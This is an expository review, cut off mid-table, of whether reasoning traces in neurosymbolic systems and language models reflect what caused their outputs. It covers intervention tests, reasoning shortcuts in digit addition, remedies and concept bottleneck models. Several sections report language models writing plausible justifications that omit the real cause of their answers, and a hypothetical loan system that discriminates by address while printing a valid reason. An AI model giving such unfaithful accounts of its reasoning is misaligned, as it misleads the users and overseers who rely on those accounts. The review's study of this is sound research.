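# Whether the reasoning traces of neural-symbolic systems show what drove the output

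## What a faithful trace would have to show

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which learns from examples, with an explicit symbolic part, which can be a set of logical rules, a program, a solver, or a knowledge graph (a store of facts in the form entity, relation, entity). The network handles tasks that nobody can write good rules for, such as reading a scanned letter. The symbolic part checks conditions, runs calculations and draws conclusions. How closely the two must be connected is a matter of convention. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system as neurosymbolic only if its symbols have defined operations that are directly involved in training or in producing the output. This definition includes a chatbot that writes a database query for a query engine to run, but not one that fetches a web page.

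Many of these systems can print the facts, rules or program steps that led to an answer, and their designers often present this *trace* as the explanation. A trace is far easier to read than the millions of numbers inside a neural network, but the network still determines the input symbols and often which rule or program runs on them. Every line of a trace can therefore be correct even if the trace leaves out the real cause of the output.

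Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a neural network and a rule engine, an ordinary program with no learning in it. The network reads the applicant's file, which contains payslips, account statements and a home address. It first writes down the debt ratio, the share of monthly income that goes on repaying debts, which is 46 percent for this applicant. Then it picks one of two decline rules, or neither. The debt rule turns down anyone whose ratio is above 40 percent. The record rule turns down anyone with a poor repayment record, and the network itself classifies the record as poor or not. The rule engine checks the condition of the chosen rule and, for this applicant, prints "declined, debt ratio too high". When the network picks neither rule, the engine approves the loan.

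Now suppose the network learned from old decisions in which loan officers turned down people from one district, and it reproduces the pattern. Applicants from elsewhere with a ratio of 46 percent get their loans because the network selects neither decline rule for them. For an applicant from the district, it selects whichever decline rule fits the file better. The printed reason is true and the arithmetic is right, but the trace omits the address, which decided the outcome.

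### Four meanings of "faithful"

Papers in this field use "faithful" for at least four properties, so whether the loan trace is faithful depends on which one the reader means.

A trace is *grounded* if its facts exist in the source it cites. The 46 percent is in the file, so the loan trace passes. A path through a knowledge graph is grounded if each of its links is in the graph. Checking this is easy and catches invented facts, but not much else. Mättas and colleagues note that in work on language models, "grounding" now often just means retrieval or citation, which guarantees neither that the symbols have the right meaning nor that the answer is correct.

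A trace is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises by the rules. The loan trace is valid too, since 46 is more than 40. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes a method that, under certain assumptions, guarantees answers that follow logically from the given context. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) applies a related standard to ARGOS, a system that adds missing commonsense facts to a logic problem and passes it to a solver. Human checkers read the reasoning behind correct answers. Where the solver had produced the answer, they accepted the reasoning if none of the added facts was wrong. They judged ARGOS's reasoning faithful in 85 percent of the cases it got right, compared with 72 percent for the free-text reasoning of Llama 8B, a small language model. These figures are useful for assessing whether the steps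 were correct, but they provide little evidence about what caused the answers, because the checkers never altered a step to see whether the answer changed. In *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues call for validity and faithfulness to be measured separately.

*Equivalent* describes a whole rule set, never a single trace. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses a graded version called fidelity, which is how often an explanation that can itself make decisions, such as a decision tree, makes the same ones as the model it explains. Equivalence is the limit of fidelity, where the rules give the same output as the model on every possible input. Such rules are both sound (they derive nothing that the model does not output) and complete (they derive everything that it does). The bank's two rules are not equivalent to its system,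 because they would decline everyone with a ratio of 46 percent and the system declines only some. Equivalent rules would have exposed the influence of the address, but they would still describe only inputs and outputs. Two programs can give the same output on every input and compute it differently, so treating fidelity as faithfulness requires an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit, that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning process.

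Finally, a trace is *causally faithful* if its stated steps determined the output. The loan trace is grounded and valid, but it isn't causally faithful.

Readers cannot detect an unfaithful trace just by reading it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. As an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful, they describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces one for each of a model's decisions. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only rate how good it sounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who relies on a risk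 score and the reasons given for it.

### Testing a trace by intervention

Showing that a trace is causally faithful requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system while the rest stays fixed. The loan file illustrates the two interventions that matter.

One test is to change a stated step and let the system run on from there. Changing 46 percent to 30 percent should lead to approval under the rules, because the applicant has never missed a payment and so neither decline rule applies. In the biased bank, however, the network switches to the record rule and marks the clean record as poor. The engine prints "declined" again with a new reason, so the output did not depend on the step that supposedly produced it.

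The other test is to change the input while holding the stated steps fixed. When the ratio stays at 46 percent but the address is changed to one in another district, the bank approves the loan, even though nothing in the trace has changed. If the trace were causally faithful, the output would have stayed the same. A trace that passes this test *mediates* the effect of the input, which means the input influences the output only through the trace.

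Let $x$ be the input, $t$ the trace, $y$ the output and $R$ the rules, and write $do(t)$ for setting the trace to $t$ by hand. The first test requires $y = R(t')$ for an edited trace $t'$. The second requires $P(y \mid do(t), x)$ to be the same for every $x$. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a definition of this kind for driving systems that write a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre before they steer. If an experimenter overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's planned path must bend to the right, and the camera image must not restore the original plan through a residual channel. Foutter and colleagues also prove that consistency between the steps is necessary but not sufficient, because a system can write consistent traces and compute the action by another path. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning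 Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point for language models, where even a chain that matches the correct solution step for step may be an explanation after the fact.

Test results depend heavily on where the experimenter intervenes. Suppose the tester at the bank freezes both the debt ratio and the choice of the debt rule. The engine can then only decline, whatever the address, and the trace passes the second test. If the tester changes the ratio to 30 percent with the rule still frozen, the engine approves, and the trace passes the first test as well. Both results are valid, but only for the engine. The address affects the decision earlier, through the choice of rule, which the tester has held fixed.

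When experimenters cannot intervene, they can still get some of the information from transcripts. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) represent a language model's reasoning as a path from prompt $P$ through written reasoning $C$ to answer $A$, with a possible shortcut straight from $P$ to $A$. They ask for three properties. The reasoning is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low. It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known, so that the conditional mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero. It is *necessary* if perturbing the reasoning changes the answer, which transcripts alone cannot show. The loan trace shows why sufficiency is weak evidence. Anyone who reads "ratio 46 percent, limit 40 percent" can predict "declined" with certainty, at the biased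 bank as well as at an honest one.

A faithful trace need not list every computation inside the network. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask only that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combine. They do not strictly require sound logic, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Because an explanation simplifies, it will not match the model on some inputs, so its failure rate is more informative than a single counterexample. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness assessed by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

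### Four points at which a trace can fail

Follow the loan file through the system and there are four places where the printed reason can come apart from the real one.

A symbol in the trace may not stand for what its name suggests. In the bank, "poor repayment record" has in effect become a label for people from one district. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Since both call for the same action, the network can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, and every decision to stop is still right. The error surfaces only when someone reuses the symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must not drive into people. To find such a fault before then, a tester has to compare the symbol with the thing it names, because checking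 the final decisions will not reveal it.

A trace can state every fact accurately and apply the chosen rule correctly, yet omit why the network chose that rule for that file. A neural component that makes this choice is a *rule selector*. The problem does not arise when a fixed set of rules all run on every input. When a network chooses among the rules, that choice is part of the decision, and an explanation that begins with the chosen rule leaves it out.

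A system may have a *bypass*, a route by which information reaches the output without appearing in the trace. For example, the bank's system could have a second connection that carries a risk score from the network directly to the final decision, so that the rule engine only supplies the text. The symbols themselves can also provide a subtler bypass. When a network passes on a score such as 0.83 instead of yes or no, the exact value can carry information unrelated to the symbol's name. Language models have a bypass by default, because they can still read the original question while writing the answer that supposedly follows from their reasoning.

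Finally, the wording that reaches the user may depart from the symbolic result. For example, the engine might output only a code, which a language model then turns into a letter that blames a low income. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a problem into logic for a solver, and then either fixed rules or a language model puts the solver's answer back into ordinary language. Fixed rules leave little room for error, but if a language model writes the final text, someone has to compare it with what the solver returned.

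### The argument that symbolic traces are faithful by construction

Many designers would say that this worry applies mostly to neural networks and that an explicit symbolic part removes it. *Logic-LM* (2023) argues that because the solver is deterministic and the answer is the result of running it, the reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar claim about the explanations its system builds from a logical program that a solver has verified. It says that these explanations rest on symbolic inference and are not text that a language model made up.

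If a rule engine computes the output, the output depends on the facts and rules given to the engine, and a user who corrects a fact can predict the result. In an article that grew out of a workshop in October 2026, Marra and colleagues accept that neurosymbolic models are typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning stays small enough to follow and that the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meaning to the symbols. Each prediction then has to pass through the predicted symbols. But they limit this claim to the explicit symbolic computation. Explanations of this kind "do not by themselves explain how the neural component produced its symbols". For that, they point to other methods, such as tracing the circuits inside the network.

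So the guarantee covers only the steps from the symbols to the symbolic result. In the loan example, it covers the comparison of 46 with 40, which nobody doubted. A wrong symbol or an unexplained choice of rule comes before those steps, a reworded letter comes after them, and a bypass skips them, so the guarantee covers none of these problems.

The condition in *Logic-LM* that the formulation be correct also mixes the question of whether the formulas produced the answer with the question of whether they accurately represent the original problem. The solver derives its answer from the formulas even when the translation is wrong, and anyone who can read the formulas can see how. A correct translation still does not show why the language model wrote those formulas and not others.

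Even in the guaranteed part of a trace, the written steps may not be the ones the solver took. The solver in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* returns an answer without a readable derivation. A separate procedure then produces one by chaining the program's rules forwards from the known facts and backwards from the goal. This derivation is a valid argument for the same conclusion, but it doesn't record the solver's search. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, since the argument and the answer rest on the same program, but describing the derivation as how the system reached its answer would overstate what it shows.

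Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone proves it, and that explanations from systems described as inherently interpretable should face the same tests as any others. Their cautionary example was attention. Researchers treated attention weights, which a network assigns to different parts of its input, as built-in explanations until experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

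### The comparison with free-text reasoning

Researchers have taken such tests much further with language models that write out their reasoning in ordinary prose, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Barez and colleagues summarize two studies from 2023 that later work followed. Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percent, and they wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. Tamera Lanham and colleagues found cases where the written steps contained errors but the final answer was correct, which suggests that the model had computed something it did not write down.

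Later work sharpens the test by fixing in advance what the answer should become. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small language models a list of facts about made-up names and a question requiring two to six lookups, and told them to write down each intermediate name. For each step, they also made a variant of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step led to a different name and therefore to a different, known answer. They then copied the network's internal activations for that step from the variant run into the original run. In Qwen3-4B, this flipped the answer to the predicted name in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent when they inserted the same activations at a random position. Editing the name in the written text flipped 88.2 percent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness.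 They may be right, but their own control suggests that the stricter method misses some real dependence: when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which the answer plainly depends on, only 83 percent of answers flipped. It is harder to explain away the drop in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose rate was 54.8 percent overall and fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six.

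The figures for text editing and patching both come from runs in which the model had answered correctly, which can inflate the scores. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) used arithmetic tasks in which a program recomputes the right answer after each edit, so they could also score cases the model had first answered wrongly. With GLM-5.3 on 1,000 tasks, counting only the correctly answered ones raised measured faithfulness by 7.4 percentage points. The gap equals $\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)/P(C{=}1)$, where $A$ is 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit and $C$ is 1 if the original answer was correct. It is zero only when $A$ and $C$ are uncorrelated, and here part of the correlation was associated with task difficulty, measured by the number of operations.

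Deleting a reasoning step is a less precise test than rewriting it. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time in 16 models. On five of six tasks, this changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini in 74 to 88 percent of cases. When GPT-5.4 classified short reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed its answer in 0.1 percent of cases. They call such reasoning decorative. Yet a single sentence of it was enough to recover GPT-5.4's answer 98.2 percent of the time, so the sentences largely repeated one another. Deleting one sentence therefore cannot distinguish a reason that doesn't affect the answer from one that does but is repeated elsewhere in the trace.

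*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to neurosymbolic practice. It had twelve open models fill in a structured form before deciding, on tasks where a fixed function computes the correct decision from the form. A chemistry grade, for example, is the weighted sum of the ticked items on a checklist. The study first checked whether each model's decision agreed with its own form. It then edited the form without changing the question, and checked whether the new decision agreed with the edited form.

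| Task | Form that the model fills in | Decision agrees with the form | Agrees both before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Weighted checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Checking a claim | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking a statement against a table | Database-style query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting what a program outputs | Values of variables, step by step | 46% | 23% |

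Larger size did not solve this problem. The largest model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, agreed with its own account of a program's run in 74 percent of cases, the best result of the twelve, but it did so both before and after the edit in only 16 percent. Somov and colleagues think a model that can work out the result from the program itself has little need for the account it has just written. Models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that repaired one, which is a problem for steering a system by correcting its checklist.

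They then made one change, having the model pass the form to an external tool instead of making the decision itself. The tool applied the fixed function, and its result counted as the answer. In tests on eight of the models, the gap fell below three percentage points in most combinations of model and task. It shrank partly because the models no longer had to do a sum that they get wrong, and partly because they could no longer answer from the question directly. This is the best evidence here for the "by construction" argument, but the support is limited because the experiment measures whether a model passes on the form it has been given. It does not show why the model ticked the boxes as it did in the first place.

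## Digit addition with right sums and wrong digits

Researchers often study symbols with the wrong meaning by having a system add handwritten digits, because anyone can check the symbols against the images. The system receives two images of single digits, usually from the public MNIST collection, and must give their sum.

### How a system learns digits from sums

DeepProbLog is a programming language that connects neural networks to probabilistic logic programs. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *DeepProbLog*, with digit addition as the opening example. The programmer writes one rule: two images have the sum $z$ if the first shows digit $a$, the second shows digit $b$, and $a+b=z$. The rule does not specify which digit an image shows, so a neural network has to learn that.

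The network takes one image and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit, then does the same for the other image. The logic program lists every pair of digits with a given sum, multiplies the two probabilities for each pair, and adds up the products. Seven pairs make 12, from 3+9 to 9+3, so

$$P(12)=\sum_{a=3}^{9} p_1(a)\,p_2(12-a)$$

where $p_1(a)$ is the probability that the first image shows $a$, and $p_2$ is the same for the second image.

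During training, the system gets the two images and the correct sum, but never the digit labels. If the sum is 12, training adjusts the network to increase $P(12)$. The derivative of $P(12)$ with respect to $p_1(5)$ is $p_2(7)$, so the more confidently the network reads the second image as 7, the harder training pushes it to read the first as 5. Two readings that add up to 12 reinforce each other whether or not they are right.

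Learning digits from their sums works well when the sums are varied enough. DeepProbLog learned to add digits faster and more accurately than a network that predicted the sum directly, and after training on single digits it could add three-digit numbers. Pairs of equal digits are the simplest way to determine what each digit must be. If two 4s must make 8 and the network reads every 4 alike, it can only read them as 4. When the training data leave out too many pairs, the network can get the sums right while misreading the digits.

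### Six readings that fit the same four sums

Suppose that training contains only 0+6=6, 2+8=10, 4+6=10 and 4+8=12. These sums are half of MNIST-EvenOdd, a test task that Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, used to study wrong symbols. Write $\alpha(d)$ for the digit that the network reports when the image shows $d$. The four sums become four equations, such as $\alpha(4)+\alpha(8)=12$, and their solutions have one free number $k$:

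$$\alpha(0)=k,\quad \alpha(2)=2+k,\quad \alpha(4)=4+k,\quad \alpha(6)=6-k,\quad \alpha(8)=8-k$$

In every training sum, one digit's reading goes up by $k$ and the other's goes down by $k$, so the total stays correct. Readings must lie between 0 and 9, so $k$ can range from 0 to 5.

| $k$ | Image of 0 | Image of 2 | Image of 4 | Image of 6 | Image of 8 | Trace for images of 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
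| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4+8=12 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5+7=12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6+6=12 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7+5=12 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8+4=12 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 9+3=12 |

Only the top row is correct. The appendix of the 2023 paper gives seven solutions, but the equations have six. The other half of MNIST-EvenOdd has four sums of odd digits, which also allow six readings, so the whole task allows 36.

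When the system with $k=1$ is shown a 4 and an 8, it prints "5+7=12". This trace passes both intervention tests from the loan example. Changing the 5 to a 4 changes the output to 11, as the rule requires, and swapping in a different image while holding the two symbols fixed leaves the output at 12. The trace is therefore valid and causally faithful, but it isn't grounded, because the first image doesn't show a 5. By contrast, the biased bank's trace made a true statement about the applicant, but that statement had not decided the case.

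Correcting a digit in such a trace by hand can make the answer wrong. If a user changes the 5 to the true 4, the sum becomes 4+7=11. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists user intervention and debugging among the things that work less well when symbols have unclear meanings.

The error may also stay hidden for some time after training. The same system reads 0 and 8 as 1 and 7 and still gets the right sum, although that pair was not in the training data. It fails on 2 and 4, which it reads as 3 and 5 and adds to 8.

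### Reasoning shortcuts and how to count them

The digits are *concepts*, human-named intermediate variables that a network predicts and a later step uses. Marconato and colleagues define a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training answers as well as any model can but does not match the true concepts. Longer training on the same data might therefore not remove a shortcut, because no error remains to correct.

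Their main theorem counts the shortcuts that a task allows. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an example, $\beta(g)$ the answer that the rules derive from them, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all maps $\alpha$ from true to predicted concepts that the network could learn. The number of maps that fit the data perfectly is

$$\sum_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}$$

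The bracket contributes 1 if the map gives the right answer on every training example and 0 otherwise. The true reading always contributes 1, and every other map that contributes 1 is a shortcut. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It covers only maps that give each concept combination one definite reading, and mixtures of such maps can add infinitely many more shortcuts.

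The count depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the architecture of the network, which fixes $\mathcal{A}$. The architecture can make a large difference. Suppose a system receives three bits and must say whether the number of 1s is odd. Each answer fits four of the eight possible inputs. If the network processes the three bits together, it can map each input to any of the four with the same answer, which gives $4^8=65{,}536$ perfect maps even when the training data contain every input. If it processes each bit separately and in the same way, only the correct map is left.

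Marconato and colleagues checked this by training 30 near-perfect models with each of three methods. Every model that processed the bits together learned a shortcut, and none that processed them separately did. For digit addition with all 100 pairs in the training data, between 83 and 100 percent of models learned a shortcut when the network took both images at once, and none did when it took them separately.

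More data of the same kind therefore does not solve the problem in general. In their review *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) state that if the rules map different concept combinations to the same answer, even infinitely many correct answers cannot single out the right concept predictor. This result applies to a network that could learn any mapping, so it does not contradict the success of separate processing. Weaker supervision allows even more wrong readings. Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition in which the sum is also an image of unknown value. A network that reads every image as 0 always satisfies the rule, because 0+0=0.

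The problem extends beyond DeepProbLog. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that shortcuts can affect any system whose training objective does not measure concept quality, including those that replace strict logic with a softer version.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding in advance whether a task has shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting them is #P-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if two digits between 0 and 3 must add up to 3, then reading every digit $d$ as $3-d$ also satisfies the rule. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that two shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry are the same failure, so a tester can treat them as one.

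### Right answers beside wrong concepts

Experiments show that systems learn these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss on MNIST-EvenOdd. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. The Semantic Loss penalizes a network during training when its outputs break the rules, while a separate neural layer predicts the sum. All three processed each image separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100, first for the sums and then for the digits. The lower rows show remedies discussed below.

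| Training on MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog (sums / digits) | Semantic Loss (sums / digits) | Logic Tensor Networks (sums / digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
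| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the digit scores are far below those from random guessing, as the equations predict, because every value of $k$ other than 0 gets all five even digits wrong. The Semantic Loss has an additional problem because its final layer works from the raw scores behind the digits. These may contain more information than the digits themselves (concept leakage), so a printed pair such as "5+7" may not have produced the sum.

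Results are less extreme on BDD-OIA, a test on real driving scenes. DeepProbLog predicted which of four actions were allowed from a dashcam image, using traffic rules and 21 yes-or-no concepts such as "red light" and "person". It scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. The counting theorem gives more than $10^{900}$ perfect maps for this task.

Shortcuts explain only part of the shortfall in the concepts. When the researchers trained the concept predictor directly on concept labels, it still scored only 60.3, so some of these concepts are hard to recognize or have poor labels. The gap of about 21 points between 39.4 and 60.3 is a better estimate of how much the missing concept labels lowered the score.

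To make such comparisons easier, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, released rsbench, a collection of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks with known shortcuts. Its countrss program counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a model. They also tested ordinary neural networks by extracting concepts from their internal activations, and concluded that good concepts remain "a far-from-solved problem" for both these networks and neural-symbolic systems.

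The 2025 review acknowledges that this matters little to a user who only wants correct answers on familiar data. It does matter for explanations and for formal verification, where engineers try to prove statements such as "the car always stops for pedestrians". If the learned pedestrian concept in the proof responds to something else, even a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for people.

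### What each remedy removes and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labels for two digits should be enough to rule out all 35 shortcuts, because fixing $\alpha(4)=4$ forces $k=0$ for the even digits and fixing $\alpha(9)=9$ does the same for the odd ones. In the experiment, though, these labels had almost no effect on DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. The theorem describes the best possible fit, which a training run may not find. The labels worked for both systems after the addition of an entropy penalty, which pushes a network to use all ten digits about equally often. This penalty suits digits better than concepts that are rare in reality.

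On the driving task, full concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. They also take a lot of work, since labelling 21 concepts in each of 16,000 training images requires 336,000 judgements. Bortolotti and colleagues nevertheless call concept labels the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts.

Sometimes one well-chosen training example is enough to rule out the wrong digits. Adding the sum 0+2=2 to the four even ones would require $k+(2+k)=2$, which leaves only $k=0$. Adding an example takes very little effort, but someone has to know which one is missing, and in driving the informative situation may be rare or dangerous.

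Another option is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts. A system that had to give the product as well as the sum could not read a 4 and an 8 as 5 and 7, since 5×7 is 35, not 32. Marconato and colleagues tried this with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Training on sums alone gave digit scores of 0.0 for all three systems. Training on products alone gave scores between 37.6 and 78.1, partly because a product of 0 doesn't determine the other digit. With both tasks together, every system scored above 98. This method requires a second set of answers for the same images, and the second task must separate concepts that the first does not. For the driving system that represents pedestrians as red lights, examples from emergency vehicles could separate the two.

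Reconstruction needs no extra labels. A second network redraws the image from the predicted digit and a description of the handwriting, which penalizes the system for giving different digits the same reading. In the table of six readings, this rules out $k=1$ to $k=4$, each of which uses some digit twice, but leaves $k=5$. For all of MNIST-EvenOdd, it reduces the 36 readings to two: the correct one and one that swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8, and 4 with 9. Reconstruction does not expose the swap because the second network can learn to draw a 4 whenever the predicted digit is 9. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives an example of a system that adds correctly and reconstructs its input while predicting the wrong digits. In the 2023 comparison, reconstruction alone did not improve the digit predictions, and it made the sums worse for two of the three systems.

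The remaining approach tries to make the system uncertain about concepts that the data may not settle. DeepProbLog cannot easily do this by itself, because it treats the two digits as independent. Suppose the correct sum is 12, and DeepProbLog gives the first image equal chances of being 4 or 5 and the second equal chances of being 8 or 7. The correct pairs, 4+8 and 5+7, then have a total probability of only one half, and the other half goes to pairs that sum to 11 or 13. Training therefore penalizes the uncertainty, and the system settles on one reading without evidence for it, as *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) also notes.

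Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, get around this by training several concept predictors in turn. BEARS rewards each predictor for correct answers and for disagreeing with the earlier ones about the concepts, then averages their predictions over whole combinations of concepts. If one predictor reads the digits as 4 and 8 and another reads them as 5 and 7, the average still puts all the probability on a sum of 12 but splits it between two values for each digit.

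One test of BEARS used sums of the digits 0 to 4 from which only the 0 can be identified. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. For DeepProbLog's digits, BEARS reduced this error from 69 to 37 percent on familiar sums and from 87 to 38 percent on unfamiliar ones, but the error for the familiar sums themselves rose from 2 to 9 percent. On the driving task, the error over all concepts together fell from 84 to 58 percent, which is still high. Training time grows with the number of predictors, and the experiments used five to ten.

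BEARS does not work out the correct digit. If it gave equal weight to all six readings, it would treat an image of a 4 as equally likely to be any digit from 4 to 9. A user would learn that the trace is unreliable, but not which digit the image shows. The uncertainty can still reduce the number of labels needed, because it helps people choose which concepts to label. In a task with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy above 90 percent, while accuracy with randomly chosen labels levelled off at around 75 percent.

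### Explanations that reach back to the pixels

In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) extend the explanation to the network's readings, working backwards from the answer to the symbols and then to the pixels.

In their example, a system compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and answers that the first is not greater than the second. The method adds the opposite claim, that the first number is greater, to the six digits the network read. These contradict each other, so the method looks for the smallest set of digits that still contradicts the claim. Here it needs only the leading 0 of the first number and the leading 1 of the second, because the first number can then be at most 3 and the second must be at least 4, whatever the other four digits are.

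The method then explains each of these two digits separately. Let $v$ be the actual image and $\kappa$ the function that the network computes. The explanation is a set of pixels $X$ such that

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i\in X} x_i=v_i\Big)\rightarrow \kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

and that would lose this guarantee if any pixel were left out. In other words, as long as the pixels in $X$ stay the same, the network gives the same reading for every possible setting of the others. A program for verifying neural networks supplies the proof.

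This provides a guarantee about the neural part of the system, which the symbolic trace lacks. The proof covers all changes to the remaining pixels, whereas an ordinary intervention tests only particular ones. It also narrows down which inputs to examine. In a puzzle about the shortest path through a grid of 25 cells, the explanations involved between four and five cells on average and took about eight minutes to compute. SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each input contributes, took more than 20 hours on the whole system and spread its explanation over all 25 cells.

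The method requires the network to process each image independently. The set of pixels is also not unique, since it depends on the order in which the program tries to discard them. If it starts at the top of the image, most of the pixels it keeps will be near the bottom. The pixels it keeps are sufficient for the reading, but they are not necessarily the ones that influenced the network most.

Applied to the system with $k=1$, the method would explain the answer 12 by the symbols 5 and 7, since neither is enough alone. It would then find pixels in the image of the 4 that guarantee the reading "5". The proof would be correct, because $\kappa$ is the network as trained, and this network reads such images as 5. The method never compares the reading with the digit someone wrote. A person who looks at the selected pixels may recognize the strokes of a 4 and discover the shortcut, but removing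 it still requires a concept label, another task or a training sum that rules it out.

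## Bird recognition through named concepts

Concept labels were the most reliable fix for misread digits, and concept bottleneck models use them from the start. These models first predict a fixed list of named concepts, such as "red wing", from an image, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out the general method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on knee x-rays and bird photographs. The second step is usually a small learned classifier rather than a set of written rules, so these models are a borderline case of neurosymbolic systems. But the concepts serve as a trace, because a user reads them to find out why the model classified a bird as a crow.

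### From photograph to concepts to species

The photographs come from CUB, a public collection of 11,788 images of 200 bird species. For each image, one crowd worker recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes as concepts and took the majority vote within each species as the true label for all its images. If most crow photographs are marked "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label, even one that hides the wings.

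Write $g$ for the network that turns an image $x$ into 112 concept scores, and $f$ for the classifier that turns the scores into a species, so that the prediction is $f(g(x))$. There are three ways to train the pair. Independent training teaches $g$ the concepts and, separately, teaches $f$ to get from the true concepts to the species. Sequential training finishes $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize

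$$L_{\text{species}}\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

where $y$ is the true species, $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used $\lambda=0.01$.

| Training | What the classifier $f$ learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
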